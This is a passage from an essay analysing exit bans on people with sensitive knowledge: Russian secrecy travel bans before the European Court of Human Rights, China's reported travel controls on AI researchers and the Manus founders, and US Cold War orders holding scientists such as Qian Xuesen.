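Bartik then went to the Moscow City Court, where the evidence against him was thin. His workbooks had contained extracts from top-secret documents, some apparently from other design bureaus. Those bureaus did not reply when asked whether the information was still sensitive. The court relied instead on Raduga's head of security, who testified that the information in Raduga's documents was still top secret. The Russian Supreme Court upheld the decision in November 1999. The ban expired in August 2001, after Bartik had been unable to travel abroad for twenty-four years. He received a passport that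 October and moved to the United States.

### How the Court reasoned

Russia first suggested that Bartik had no case because he now lived in the United States. The Court disagreed, since he had received his passport only after waiting the full five years, and no Russian authority had admitted a wrong or compensated him. Refusing him a passport had restricted his right to leave, so Russia had to justify it. Protocol 4 sets nearly the same test as Article 12(3) of the ICCPR, so the Court examined in turn the legal basis, the aim and whether the ban was "necessary in a democratic society".

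Bartik argued that the ban had no legal basis because he had never signed a contract with the clause that the 1996 law required. The government pointed to his 1989 undertaking and said that Raduga had not issued a new contract because the law took effect only a day before he left. The Court accepted the ban as lawful because Soviet and Russian legislation had both provided for such restrictions. This is the least convincing part of the judgment, because the 1996 law made the signed clause a condition and the Court did not explain why Russia could impose the ban without it.

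The Court also accepted that national security was a legitimate aim, so it had to decide whether the ban was necessary. Bartik had handed in his classified material before he applied for a passport, and the government did not dispute that he wanted to make a private visit. But the law made no allowance for the purpose or length of a trip. The commission and the Russian courts had considered only whether the information was still sensitive, not whether keeping Bartik in Russia would protect it or whether a milder measure would be enough.

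The Court's central finding was that the link between the ban and its "purported protective function" was missing. The Soviet state had combined its travel ban with censorship of letters, restrictions on emigration and a ban on unsupervised contact with foreigners, which left people few ways to pass a secret abroad. By the time Bartik applied, Russians could write to foreigners freely and meet them in Moscow. An engineer could give away a secret without leaving the country, so a ban on private travel did little to protect it.

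A government can fix an overlong ban by shortening it, but this objection also applies to short bans, which are hard to justify if they do not protect the secret at all. The Court gave other reasons too, including Russia's broken promise of 1996 and the burden on Bartik after so many years without travel. It awarded him the 3,000 euros he had asked for.

However, this reasoning overlooks that travel may increase the risk of disclosure even when secrets can be disclosed without it. A former rocket engineer in Berlin is beyond the reach of the Russian police, so the threat of prosecution deters him less, and a foreign intelligence service can approach him more easily. Russia had not explained to the Court how the ban served security, so the judges did not have to address these points.

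### The officer who had signed

Russia had a better chance to defend the ban in Sergey Soltysyak's case. He had served as a military officer at the Baikonur space launch site in Kazakhstan, where he had access to top-secret data on rocket tests. In 1999 he signed a standard contract accepting restrictions on his rights, and received a 20 percent pay rise for his access to secrets. After he retired in 2004, officials destroyed his service travel document and refused to issue a new passport. His father and brother lived in Kyiv, and he had an aunt and uncle in Latvia.

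In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the government told the European Court of Human Rights that Soltysyak's case differed from Bartik's because Soltysyak was a soldier and had agreed to the ban. It also argued that Russia could not protect him abroad, where foreign agents or terrorists might get hold of what he knew. The Court called the suggestion that he would be abducted "mere conjecture", because nobody had assessed the risk in his case. It accepted that states may restrict soldiers' rights more than civilians' but held that a restriction must still serve its purpose. The ban did not, because Soltysyak, like Bartik, could have passed on his information without going abroad.

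The Court also found that Russia had broken its own time limit. Soltysyak had last seen secret information in December 2003, so the five-year limit ended in December 2008. The passport office had barred him from travelling abroad until August 2009, so the last eight months of the ban had no legal basis.

### The Constitutional Court's compromise

Russia's Constitutional Court considered the rule in June 2012, in a case brought by Alexander Ilchenko, a retired officer of the army's General Staff. It upheld the law but gave a binding interpretation of it. According to *Judgment of the Constitutional Court of 7 June 2012 № 14-П*, a summary from the Moscow university HSE, courts reviewing a ban may not rely only on the fact that a person had access to secrets. They must also consider what the person knew, whether it is still secret, why the person wants to travel and any other relevant circumstances.

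That brought Russian law close to the UN Human Rights Committee's position on state secrets. In December 2012 the commission for protecting state secrets also issued guidelines listing factors such as how often a person had seen top-secret material, what damage disclosure would cause, where the person was going and whether a close relative had died.

The ruling seems to have changed little in Russian courts. In 2013 they upheld a travel ban on Alexander Burnayev, a former investigator in the FSB, Russia's security service. He had seen a top-secret file about a theft committed in Russia by a Russian. In 2008, while still in his job, he had taken a holiday in the United Arab Emirates.

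### Sent abroad for work, barred from private trips

The European Court of Human Rights decided the complaints of Burnayev, Ilchenko and eight other men together in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018). The lead applicant, Gennady Berkovich, had worked since 1973 at a state design bureau for air-defence weapons. Between 1993 and 2004, the bureau sent him to France, China and Greece twice each. After he left in 2004, it kept his passport, and the authorities barred him from private travel until February 2009.

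Berkovich argued that his official trips showed the ban was unnecessary. The Moscow City Court replied that his bureau had needed him personally and could not send anyone who knew less. The bureau had therefore accepted the risk of sending him to China, despite the secrets he knew, when it needed his work done. Similarly, Ilchenko's former department barred him from private travel until 2014 but did not object to official missions.

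Igor Boldyrev, a former soldier, suffered most from the rule. He was the only son of elderly, disabled parents in Estonia and had visited them more than ten times during his service. After he left the army, the authorities refused to let him visit them. The Moscow City Court held that his parents' poor health was "of no legal significance". When his mother died in November 2009, he applied for a passport to attend her funeral and received no answer.

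Citing these facts, the Court called the government's claim that the ban protected people from danger abroad "disingenuous". The men should have been in most danger while they still handled current secrets, yet several had travelled freely then. The only trips Russia restricted were private ones after they had left their jobs.

Russia also argued that the men had given up their right to travel by signing their contracts. The Court rejected this for two reasons. First, the men had not freely consented, because they could not negotiate the standard terms and needed clearance to keep their jobs. Their extra pay was for handling secrets and stopped when they left, so it did not compensate them for the years they could not travel. Second, even valid consent could not make up for the lack of a link between the ban and security. The second reason matters more for other countries, because a state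 could fix the first problem by negotiating contracts individually and paying people throughout the ban.

### How isolated Russia was

The Court gave more weight to the practice of other European states from one judgment to the next. In *Bartik* it noted that the founding members of the Council of Europe had never restricted their nationals' private trips abroad. Estonia, Georgia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had repealed their secrecy bans when they became democracies. Azerbaijan abolished its ban in December 2005, and by 2011 Russia was the only member that still had one. The Court therefore required Russia to give a "particularly compelling justification", which Russia could not provide.

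In *Berkovich* Russia replied that other governments controlled holders of state secrets through secret rules. It alleged that Greek ministries used internal regulations to stop employees going abroad, and that Dutch soldiers and intelligence officers could not visit countries such as Iran and Belarus. The Court said that precautions about war zones were not comparable to a ban on leaving the country. This did not fully answer Russia's point, because the alleged Dutch rule went beyond war zones and the Court did not specifically address the alleged Greek one.

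The European consensus does not fully extend to emigration. The Court's 2011 survey found that Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine still temporarily restricted permanent emigration, though not private trips, by people with past access to secrets. The Court did not say whether those rules were lawful, since none of the complaints against Russia was about emigration.

### Restrictions the Court has accepted

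The Court and the former European Commission of Human Rights, which screened complaints until the late 1990s, have allowed other restrictions on leaving, including for people who have not done their military service. In 1995 the Commission accepted Finland's refusal to give a draft evader a passport, as the UN Human Rights Committee had done in Peltonen v. Finland, and in 1997 it accepted a comparable restriction in Cyprus. The Commission also let Sweden stop a psychiatric patient from travelling because she had not arranged care at her destination.

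Pending criminal proceedings are another ground for an exit ban, as they are under the ICCPR. According to the *Guide on Article 2 of Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention* (2025), prepared by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, the Court considers the risk of flight, the seriousness of the charge and the pace of the investigation. The Court accepted a Romanian ban that the authorities reviewed every thirty days over three months. But even a complicated case does not justify a ban for the entire proceedings.

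The Court also accepted an Italian travel ban on a parent who owed child maintenance, which the authorities had reassessed three times in about two years. In each of these examples, the government could explain why the person's absence would cause the harm it wanted to prevent. A suspect who flees may never stand trial, and a conscript who stays abroad does not serve. Russia could not show why a person's travel abroad would lead to the disclosure of state secrets.

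*Mørck Jensen v. Denmark* (2022) concerned a restriction closer to a general rule. Denmark made it a crime to enter or stay, without permission, in areas where a terrorist organisation was a party to an armed conflict. The Court found no violation. It gave weight to the quality of Denmark's judicial review and to whether the government kept the list of areas up to date. So a government can restrict travel for a whole population without first assessing each person, at least when the rule covers a few dangerous places and people can still travel elsewhere.

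### What the judgments leave undecided

All three judgments concern a blanket ban on private travel by people who had already left their jobs. The Court has not ruled on an individual order based on evidence that a particular person was likely to disclose a particular secret. One of the *Berkovich* applicants, Alexander Yenin, had seen documents that apparently identified FSB informants, whose lives might depend on secrecy. He won along with the others because the Russian authorities had not assessed the risk he posed. If they had found signs that he was planning to meet a foreign intelligence officer, the case would have been much harder. They would still have had to explain how stopping the trip would protect the informants when he could send the names from Sochi, where he lived.

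None of the applicants wanted to leave to do the same work for a foreign state. The Court's argument works well for information that can be sent in a letter, but less well for skills, such as diagnosing why a rocket engine keeps failing, which a foreign employer can use for years and which are harder to supply from a distance. This distinction may also matter for AI experts, but a government relying on it would be trying to withhold a person's labour from a rival rather than keep a secret, and it would have to justify that aim separately.

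Future judges might also examine the link between a ban and its purpose less strictly. *The ECtHR's suitability test in national security cases* (Jing, 2023) argues that the Court assesses this link in two ways, one giving priority to human rights and the other to national security. A government with a narrower ban and real evidence would try to persuade the Court to take the second approach.

### What Russia did afterwards

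Russia paid the compensation but did not change the law. In *Berkovich* the government argued that its 1996 promise had never meant full repeal, and that a working group set up in 2011 had drafted new legislation. The Court found no sign that this work had produced any result. It held that Russia's long failure to implement the earlier judgments was inconsistent with its Convention obligations, and left the remedy to the Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives that supervises compliance. In July 2019 the Committee closed the *Bartik* and *Soltysyak* cases as far as the two men were concerned, but the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/ResDH(2019)165* (2019) kept the question of the law open.

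Russia then sent the Committee a plan, which the Council of Europe published as *Communication from the Russian Federation concerning the case of Berkovich and Others* (2019). The plan described appeals to a government commission as an effective remedy and reported that successful appeals had risen from 29 of 104 in 2017 to 40 of 116 in 2018. In *Russia says it’s fulfilling its obligations as a member of the Council* (2019), the Russian news site Meduza checked these figures against the commission's annual reports. The figures were accurate, but the plan left out earlier years. The commission had granted 79 percent of appeals in 2006 and 68 percent in 2012, when it received 325 appeals. In the first ten months of 2019 it granted 26 percent.

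It is unclear how many people the ban affects. According to the government's plan, refusals on secrecy grounds were about 0.02 percent of passports, which would be roughly 1,000 in 2018. The *Berkovich* applicants said that hundreds of thousands of people were under restrictions. Both figures could be right, because people who know they are under a ban have little reason to apply for a passport.

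The Russian authorities kept applying the rule after *Berkovich*. In August 2019 the Russian Supreme Court upheld a former FSB officer's travel ban, which was to last until 2021. The officer then complained to the European Court of Human Rights in *Baranov v. Russia* (2020).

Russia stopped being a member of the Council of Europe on 16 March 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and a party to the Convention on 16 September. The Council's *Execution of the European Court of Human Rights’ Judgments* lists 63 problems in Russia that the Committee of Ministers had considered resolved before then, and the travel ban is not among them. In October 2019 the government still described the five-year restriction as current law and said work on possible amendments was "still ongoing". It is unclear whether Russia has changed the rule since. Russians stopped from leaving since September 2022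 cannot complain about it to the Strasbourg court, although Article 12 of the ICCPR still binds Russia.

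## China's travel controls on AI researchers and founders

According to press reports, Chinese officials now control the foreign travel of AI specialists at private companies, even those who have never handled state secrets, because they consider these specialists important to the country. Russia's travel ban, by contrast, covers people who have had access to classified information. Nearly everything known about the Chinese controls comes from unnamed sources. The Chinese government has also published border rules that allow exit bans for breaches of technology-export law, but they are narrower than the reported practice.

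### Advice against travel and passports at DeepSeek

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, without forbidding it outright. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a republished Bloomberg article, cites that report and adds that some AI engineers at private companies had for some time needed to report foreign trips to the authorities, though they did not always need approval. Advice and reporting duties do not formally stop people from leaving, but an engineer may well hesitate to ignore the advice of a government that also regulates their employer.

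The claim that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, holds its researchers' passports is harder to assess. Some accounts date the practice to 2025, while The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says the controls there began in 2026. The article also says, citing Bloomberg's report of May 2026, that other private companies were asking top researchers to hand in their passports. But the Bloomberg text that ThePrint republished mentions passport custody only at state-owned enterprises, which keep the passports of senior executives and Communist Party officials. The passport claim is less well supported than the approval requirement that Bloomberg did report. If the claim is true, any researcher whose passport is held cannot leave the country, even if no official has issued an exit ban.

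### The founders of Manus

Manus makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It started in China and later moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company and that Manus would close its Chinese operations, according to Fortune (2026). Chinese authorities soon said they would review the deal, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

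In March 2026, China barred Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. The Financial Times reported the ban, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. The founders could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*, and Manus was looking for lawyers and consultants to help resolve the matter. National Technology News' *China bars founders of AI agent Manus from leaving country* adds that the authorities had not charged either man or placed them under formal investigation.

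The Chinese government did not confirm the ban. Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban Involving Manus* (2026) records that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, told reporters the next day that he was unaware of the matter. But the Wall Street Journal also reported the restriction, in an article whose headline The Wire China lists, and said Beijing was considering penalties for key figures at the company. This is the best-documented case of China stopping AI specialists from leaving, because two newspapers reported it and the people involved were named.

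In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that had summoned Manus's founders, blocked Meta's purchase of the company. NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) quotes the political scientist Dylan Loh, who thought Beijing wanted to signal that it would prevent talent, technology, data and capital in strategic fields from leaking out. On 11 August Manus announced that it would soon operate independently again. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) attributes this step to the Chinese decision.

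A few days later the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the exit ban. According to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), a Portuguese account of that report, Xiao had told employees he intended to return to Singapore soon. Regulators still had to give final approval to the plan to undo the sale. It is unclear whether either founder has since left China.

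The ban can be defended as a way to keep two witnesses available. Xiao and Ji lived in Singapore, so they could have avoided further questioning by going home, which would have hampered the review. Russia never had such a direct argument for keeping Arkady Bartik in the country. However, the timing also fits a less acceptable purpose, using the founders' freedom to put pressure on Meta. The ban began during the review, and officials reportedly planned to end it once the companies were separating. The two purposes are compatible, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more. Fortune notes that Beijing routinely bars people from leaving when they might face investigation, so the founders' treatment may not have been specific to AI.

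### Prior approval for researchers and their families

Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that Chinese officials had told some start-up founders, researchers and executives that they needed permission before travelling abroad. The requirement affects people who are not suspected of anything. China had long restricted nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies. Officials were now applying such controls to private companies too, and choosing people by their importance to the country rather than only by seniority or employer.

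Bloomberg could not establish how many people the requirement covered or which jobs it might cover later. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its questions. Bloomberg's sources said the plan was not necessarily connected with Manus.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to some relatives. According to 黃's summary of the report for a Taiwanese news site, *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), the spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives now need approval even for short trips. It is unclear whether this applies to the families of all restricted specialists. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports that two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists to seek approval for family trips, and that the government planned to lengthen the list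 of restricted people over time.

Both reports come from one news organisation and rely on anonymous sources. Neither cites a written rule or names anyone who was refused permission. Still, they are consistent with each other and with the older controls on state employees, so the basic account is plausible. They describe a system of permissions, and 黃 notes that it is not a total ban. How harsh it is depends on how often officials refuse permission, which nobody outside the government seems to know.

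The rule for relatives is the hardest to explain as protection of technology, because a founder's young children do not know how to train AI models. But a founder whose family remains in China has a strong reason to return, and officials who review family trips would notice a household preparing to emigrate. Soviet officials apparently reasoned the same way when they offered Sergei Polikanov a trip abroad only without his family. The most natural explanation is that Chinese officials have the same purpose, though this does not appear in the reports.

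China has also restricted travel by relatives of people in other fields. In *EU/China* (2026), a letter to the European Union's foreign policy chief, Amnesty International objects to exit bans on human rights defenders accused or convicted of national security crimes, and on their relatives. It says the authorities rely on vaguely defined security grounds in these cases.

### What Order No. 841 allows

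The new border rules are in Order No. 841 of the State Council (2026), China's cabinet. The cabinet approved the order on 29 June, Premier Li Qiang signed it on 22 July, and the government published it on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Most of the order's 19 articles cover matters such as safety warnings for tourists, visa applications by foreigners and agencies that arrange travel papers.

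The order supplements Article 12(5) of the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012). That provision bars citizens from leaving if a State Council department decides that their departure may endanger national security or national interests. The department does not have to find that the person broke any law, and "interests" could include almost anything the government values. Article 4 of the order adds three specific grounds for barring Chinese citizens from leaving.

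| Ground in Article 4 | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the detention ends |
| Unlawful or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or a provincial government after verification by a body such as an embassy | Six months to three years after return to China |
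| Breach of export-control, technology-transfer or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | State Council departments, including the commerce ministry | No limit stated |

Unlike the other two grounds, the technology ground has no time limit. It also requires no conviction, fine or other earlier finding, whereas the authorities can ban someone for document fraud only after detaining them for it. The commerce ministry could apparently decide by itself both that an engineer had broken the technology rules and that the engineer must stay. A breach that "may endanger" industrial or technological security is enough, even if no harm has occurred.

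Commentators disagree on whether the order allows exit bans on people who have not committed a violation. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the provision as applying only to a citizen who has committed a relevant violation. They conclude that the authorities may not restrict anyone "solely by reason of his or her occupation or employer". CISTEC, a Japanese export-control organisation, describes Article 4 in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever there is a risk to national security, not only where someone has broken export-control rules, and gives the Manus case as an example.

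The wording of Article 4 favours Song and Guan, since all three of its grounds start from unlawful conduct. CISTEC's description fits Article 12(5) of the underlying law better. The disagreement has limited practical effect, however, because a ministry that cannot prove a breach might still use Article 12(5), which is vaguer than the grounds in Order No. 841 and remains in force.

Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to give the person a written statement of the facts, reasons, legal basis and available remedies. The authority may withhold the statement if disclosure could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Immigration officers who enforce the ban may pass on only what the authority has included in its notice, so an officer who stops a researcher at Beijing airport might be unable to explain why.

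Two other provisions could affect technologists. Article 3 lets officials question travellers about their reasons for leaving and require documents and electronic data. It also makes anyone who issues an invitation responsible for its accuracy, and officials may refuse exit to a traveller who gives false information. A researcher invited to a foreign laboratory might have to prove the purpose of the visit. CISTEC points out that Article 28 of the 2012 law lets the authorities stop even foreigners from leaving on grounds in other laws and regulations, which could include breaches of export controls.

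### Sending technical staff abroad

A second regulation, Order No. 837 on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July 2026. Article 13 bars investors from using staff transfers to export technology whose export the state prohibits. According to the translation in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, the methods covered include sending technical personnel abroad, organising people to work in other countries, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training. Investors need a licence to transfer technology in these ways if its export is restricted rather than prohibited.

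The law firm Reed Smith (2026) considers this an important change because earlier rules on outbound investment did not explicitly apply export controls to postings and training. The article forbids companies to transfer controlled technology by moving the people who understand it, but it does not restrict a person's freedom to travel. Article 14 leaves the entry and exit of staff to other laws.

But the two orders can apply to the same conduct. If an AI company relocates its core team to Singapore and the engineers there rebuild a system whose export from China requires a licence, the company may have broken Article 13 of Order No. 837. If an engineer who took part returns to China to visit family, the commerce ministry might treat the transfer as a breach of technology rules and impose an exit ban under Order No. 841. Neither order spells out this sequence, but Song and Guan advise companies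 to take particular care when relocating a core team, when employees join foreign competitors, and when a change of control moves technology abroad.

Companies may struggle to know what they are allowed to send abroad. The State Council's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001), the main regulation on technology imports and exports, defines an export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. The definition covers technical secrets, technical services and "other" forms of transfer. Song and Guan tell companies to consider whether a conversation, remote access to a system or files in cloud storage could count as an export. They advise key technical staff to check in advance whether their material is controlled, and to keep a record of the check.

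### China's reasons

Chinese officials have explained the exit rules mainly as a response to crime. In an official question-and-answer session reproduced by Zhitongcaijing (2026), they said some citizens are tricked into going abroad, or give false reasons for leaving, and end up in illegal gambling or telephone and internet fraud. They said others transfer technology illegally after they leave. Song and Guan accept the government's position that the order is meant to balance openness and security rather than to reduce travel. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists protecting travellers' rights among the order's aims, along with protecting "sovereignty, security and development interests".

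The fraud problem explains much of Article 3, but efforts to fight it have also restricted innocent people. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that authorities required extra paperwork and approvals from passport applicants from areas with a reputation for online fraud or illegal emigration, and often denied passports to those who could not meet the requirements.

The government's concern about losing technology is reasonable. Much of the knowledge at a leading AI laboratory is in the heads of a few people, including which training methods failed and how to keep a large computing cluster running. A competitor can gain that knowledge by hiring them, even if the laboratory encrypts its files. Manus showed how a company could develop with Chinese talent, move abroad and then sell itself to an American rival. The consultancy Trivium, quoted by the Associated Press, saw the border rules as another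 sign of "just how serious China is" about stopping such transfers.

Officials gave a similar explanation for Order No. 837 in Xinhua's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026). They cited rising geopolitical risk and sharper international competition, said that departmental rules no longer met the country's needs, and described the order's countermeasures against foreign governments and companies as defensive. China does compete with the United States over AI, and a non-authoritarian government could also worry about losing important technology to a rival.

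These reasons justify controls on technology transfers better than controls on holidays. An engineer who visits Thailand for a week and returns has not taken a job with a competitor. A short trip does give a foreign company or intelligence service a chance to recruit the engineer, who might also decide not to return. But the government could address the risk of recruitment with warnings and secrecy rules, and anyone who travels might stay abroad. Bloomberg suggested that the controls could even encourage some engineers to leave early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

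### The gap between the rules and the practice

An exit ban for technology reasons under Order No. 841 depends on a person's conduct, while a restriction under the reported approval system depends on how valuable officials think the person is. An AI researcher who has never broken a rule falls outside Article 4 but may still need permission for a family holiday.

Article 12(5) of the 2012 law might support some refusals, if a State Council department decides that a researcher's departure would endanger national interests. But that provision covers decisions to stop a particular person and does not require anyone to ask permission before every trip. Song and Guan say that Order No. 841 does not introduce a new exit-approval system. The reports do not identify a legal basis for the controls. Officials may be relying on rules for people with access to classified material, or on unpublished instructions.

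The difference also affects what a person can do about a restriction. Song and Guan distinguish a formal exit ban from an employer's internal procedures for approving travel and holding passports. They write that a person who travels without an employer's approval has generally committed an internal disciplinary breach, and that border officers can enforce a restriction only after a competent authority has imposed it and notified them. They are writing about public officials, but the distinction seems to matter for private employees too. If an agency informally tells a researcher not to travel and the researcher stays home, there may never be a formal ban, and the duty to give written reasons under Article 6 would then not apply.

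An informal system can restrict more people than the published one while producing fewer decisions that anyone can challenge. This is partly speculation, since the reports do not describe how officials communicate refusals, but it would explain why the government needs no new law to extend the approval requirement to spouses and children.

### Order No. 841 under the Article 12 test

China has not ratified the ICCPR, so Article 12 serves here as a standard of comparison rather than a binding rule. By that standard, Order No. 841 has some strengths. The government has published it, it specifies which authorities decide, and its technology ground requires a breach of the rules. By contrast, Soviet refuseniks had no such law to read, and Russia imposed its ban on people who had broken no rule.

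The order is weaker on precision, because Article 4 covers breaches of unspecified "other regulations" and harm that has not occurred. The definition of a technology export is also broad, so an engineer may not know whether a conference talk was a breach. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) argues that the order gives administrators more discretion to bar people arbitrarily and violates the right to leave.

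The aim is acceptable only in some cases. Keeping missile guidance technology from a hostile state is plainly a matter of national security. But "industrial security" could also mean protecting a Chinese company's commercial lead, and Article 12(3) does not list economic advantage. A ministry would have to explain in each case how the breach endangered more than a company's profits.

The order falls furthest short on proportionality. A past breach is relevant evidence, since someone who has already passed controlled technology to a foreign company may do so again. But Article 4 does not require officials to consider whether a fine, a prosecution or a ban on working for that company would be enough. It also does not limit how long a technology ban can last or require regular reviews. In González del Río v. Peru, the UN Human Rights Committee objected to a ban with no foreseeable end. Order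 No. 841 sets a three-year maximum for people who endanger national security abroad, so it is hard to see why a breach of export rules should justify a longer ban.

The exception to the notice requirement could undo much of the protection in Article 6. A technology ban already rests on a security claim, so the authority imposing it can easily say that giving reasons might affect national security. Article 6 does not require the authority to notify the person once the danger has passed.

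Even so, officials could apply the order in a way that met the test, though it does not require them to. For example, a court might convict a chip engineer of sending controlled designs to a foreign manufacturer, and the engineer might then accept a job there. The ministry could ban the engineer from leaving for six months, with a right of appeal, and give written reasons, including why an order not to work for the manufacturer would fail once the engineer was abroad. That would be a much stronger case than any Russia presented in Strasbourg.

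### The reported practice under the same test

The approval system appears to lack the required legal basis, unless the reports overlooked a published rule. People on the list cannot check the criteria or predict when officials will take them off it.

Requiring permission to travel is less severe than a complete ban and could in theory be more proportionate than the Russian rule. Officials can consider where a researcher is going, for how long and why, which Russian law did not allow. They also select people individually instead of restricting everyone with a certain clearance. If they refused only trips that posed a specific danger, gave reasons and allowed an appeal, the practice would be easier to defend.

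A researcher's importance does not show that letting them travel would be dangerous. The Committee has said that holding state secrets is not enough to justify a ban, and talent is a weaker ground because a talented person may know no secrets. If the purpose of the controls is to keep skilled workers for Chinese industry, that aim falls outside Article 12(3), as did Leonid Brezhnev's aim of keeping academicians in the Soviet Union.

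The Manus ban had a clearer purpose, because officials were conducting a review and the founders had information about it. But an investigation that has produced no charges supports a ban less strongly than a criminal case does, and officials could have considered a written undertaking to return or questioning by video. If the ban ended in August, it lasted about five months, which is short compared with the cases before the Committee. The ban would be much harder to defend if officials kept it in place to force the sale's reversal, because they would then have been using the founders' presence as leverage over Meta.

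Restrictions on relatives have the weakest justification. A spouse has a separate right to leave, so the government would have to show that the spouse's own trip would endanger national security. Keeping relatives in the country to make sure an expert returns does not meet that requirement. It also interferes with family life, which counted against Turkmenistan in Ruzimatov's case.

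## How the United States held back scientists in the Cold War, and how its courts responded

In the early 1950s the United States also kept scientists in the country because of what they knew, without charging them with a crime. Officials ordered foreigners, most of them Chinese, not to leave, and refused passports to American citizens they suspected of communist sympathies. The Supreme Court later limited the passport refusals, but the rule that lets officials stop a foreigner from leaving because of his or her technical knowledge is still in force.

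### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-shen in American records) came to the United States as a student in 1935 and joined a group of rocket researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*, a page from Caltech's aerospace laboratories (GALCIT), places him in the founding team of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *Telegram 678 to Geneva*, a State Department cable, Hoover (1955) noted that he had become a permanent resident in 1947 and had worked on classified projects.

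In June 1950 the government withdrew Qian's security clearance because it believed he had been a Communist in the 1930s, which he denied. According to *America's Greatest Strategic Blunder*, a blog essay by danieltanfh95 that criticizes the decision, the evidence was a social gathering in 1938 and an FBI claim that a party membership list included him under an alias. Qian could no longer do classified research, and he arranged to go to China, where his elderly father lived. His mentor Theodore von Kármán recalls in *Dr. Tsien of Red China* that immigration officers arrested Qian as he was about to leave and held him for two weeks. Qian then spent five years in the United States against his will, "under constant threat of deportation".

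In 1951 immigration officials ordered Qian deported as a former Communist Party member. They did not carry out the order, because other officials thought his knowledge would help China. In the meantime he had to stay within Los Angeles County. Ordering him deported and keeping him in the country would be consistent if the aim was to hold him until his knowledge was out of date and then expel him, but nobody told Qian how long that would take.

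### The power to stop foreigners leaving

The first departure orders rested on a law from the First World War that Congress had extended in 1941. It let the president control travel across the border in wartime or during a national emergency. Congress re-enacted the power in the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, and President Harry Truman issued a new proclamation under it in 1953. According to Seton Hall University, the act and the proclamation, together with State Department regulations, were the basis for detaining some 120 Chinese intellectuals.

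The American system worked differently from the Soviet one. In August 1955 the American negotiator U. Alexis Johnson told Wang Bingnan, his Chinese counterpart at talks in Geneva, that foreigners needed no exit permit and could simply book a ticket and leave. The government therefore had to issue an order against each person it wanted to stop (Johnson 1955, *Despatch 2 from Geneva*). Most Chinese students never received one.

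The Justice Department began issuing orders barring people from leaving in late 1950, as a temporary measure. From April 1952, a research board at the Defense Department was supposed to decide whose training made it dangerous to let them leave. Officials counted 120 people under orders in May 1954 and 129 in March 1955, while the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy later gave a total of about 150. The figures probably differ because of when and how each body counted.

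### The argument inside the government

Dan Kimball, the Navy's under secretary, was the best-known advocate of holding Qian. Writers attribute to him, in varying words, the remark that Qian was worth several army divisions and that Kimball would rather shoot him than let him go. He was worried more about Qian's ability than about any particular secret. Danieltanfh95 quotes Kimball as later calling the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did", but both remarks reached the public second-hand.

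By 1954 the State Department wanted most of the orders lifted. That May, Everett Drumright, a senior official for East Asia, reviewed the policy in a confidential memorandum, *Certain Mainland Chinese Prevented from Departing From the United States*. He concluded that "very few if any" of the 120 were of such scientific stature that their work in China would harm American security. The memorandum is strong evidence against the programme because it is a confidential assessment from inside the government. It also suggests that the Defense Department's screening had been far too broad.

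Drumright was mainly concerned about a group of Americans held by China, some of whom had been in jail for three or four years. He thought the departure orders lent plausibility to China's claim that the United States was doing the same. That month a Chinese spokesman told a reporter that the imprisoned Americans were hostages for fifty students, according to a cable from the secretary of state (Dulles, 1954, *396.1 GE/5–554*).

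Attorney General Herbert Brownell would cooperate in re-examining the cases only if the State Department agreed to release Chinese scientists solely in direct exchange for Americans. Drumright called such a barter "dubious morally and legally" and pointed out that it had nothing to do with the legal basis for the orders. The orders rested on the danger of a person's knowledge, which does not depend on whether China frees a prisoner. In June the department asked for releases in batches of ten or fifteen, with "no implication of exchange of hostages", according to the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation* (1954).

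### How Qian got out

By Hoover's account, Qian's was the only order still in force after 24 March 1955. That summer Qian managed to send a letter to Chen Shutong, a senior Chinese politician, asking for help. The talks in Geneva opened on 1 August, and China announced that it was freeing eleven American airmen it had convicted of spying. On 2 August Johnson told Wang that the United States was not preventing any Chinese from leaving. This was apparently untrue, since Washington did not revoke Qian's order until 3 August. Johnson repeated the assurance when they met on 4 August.

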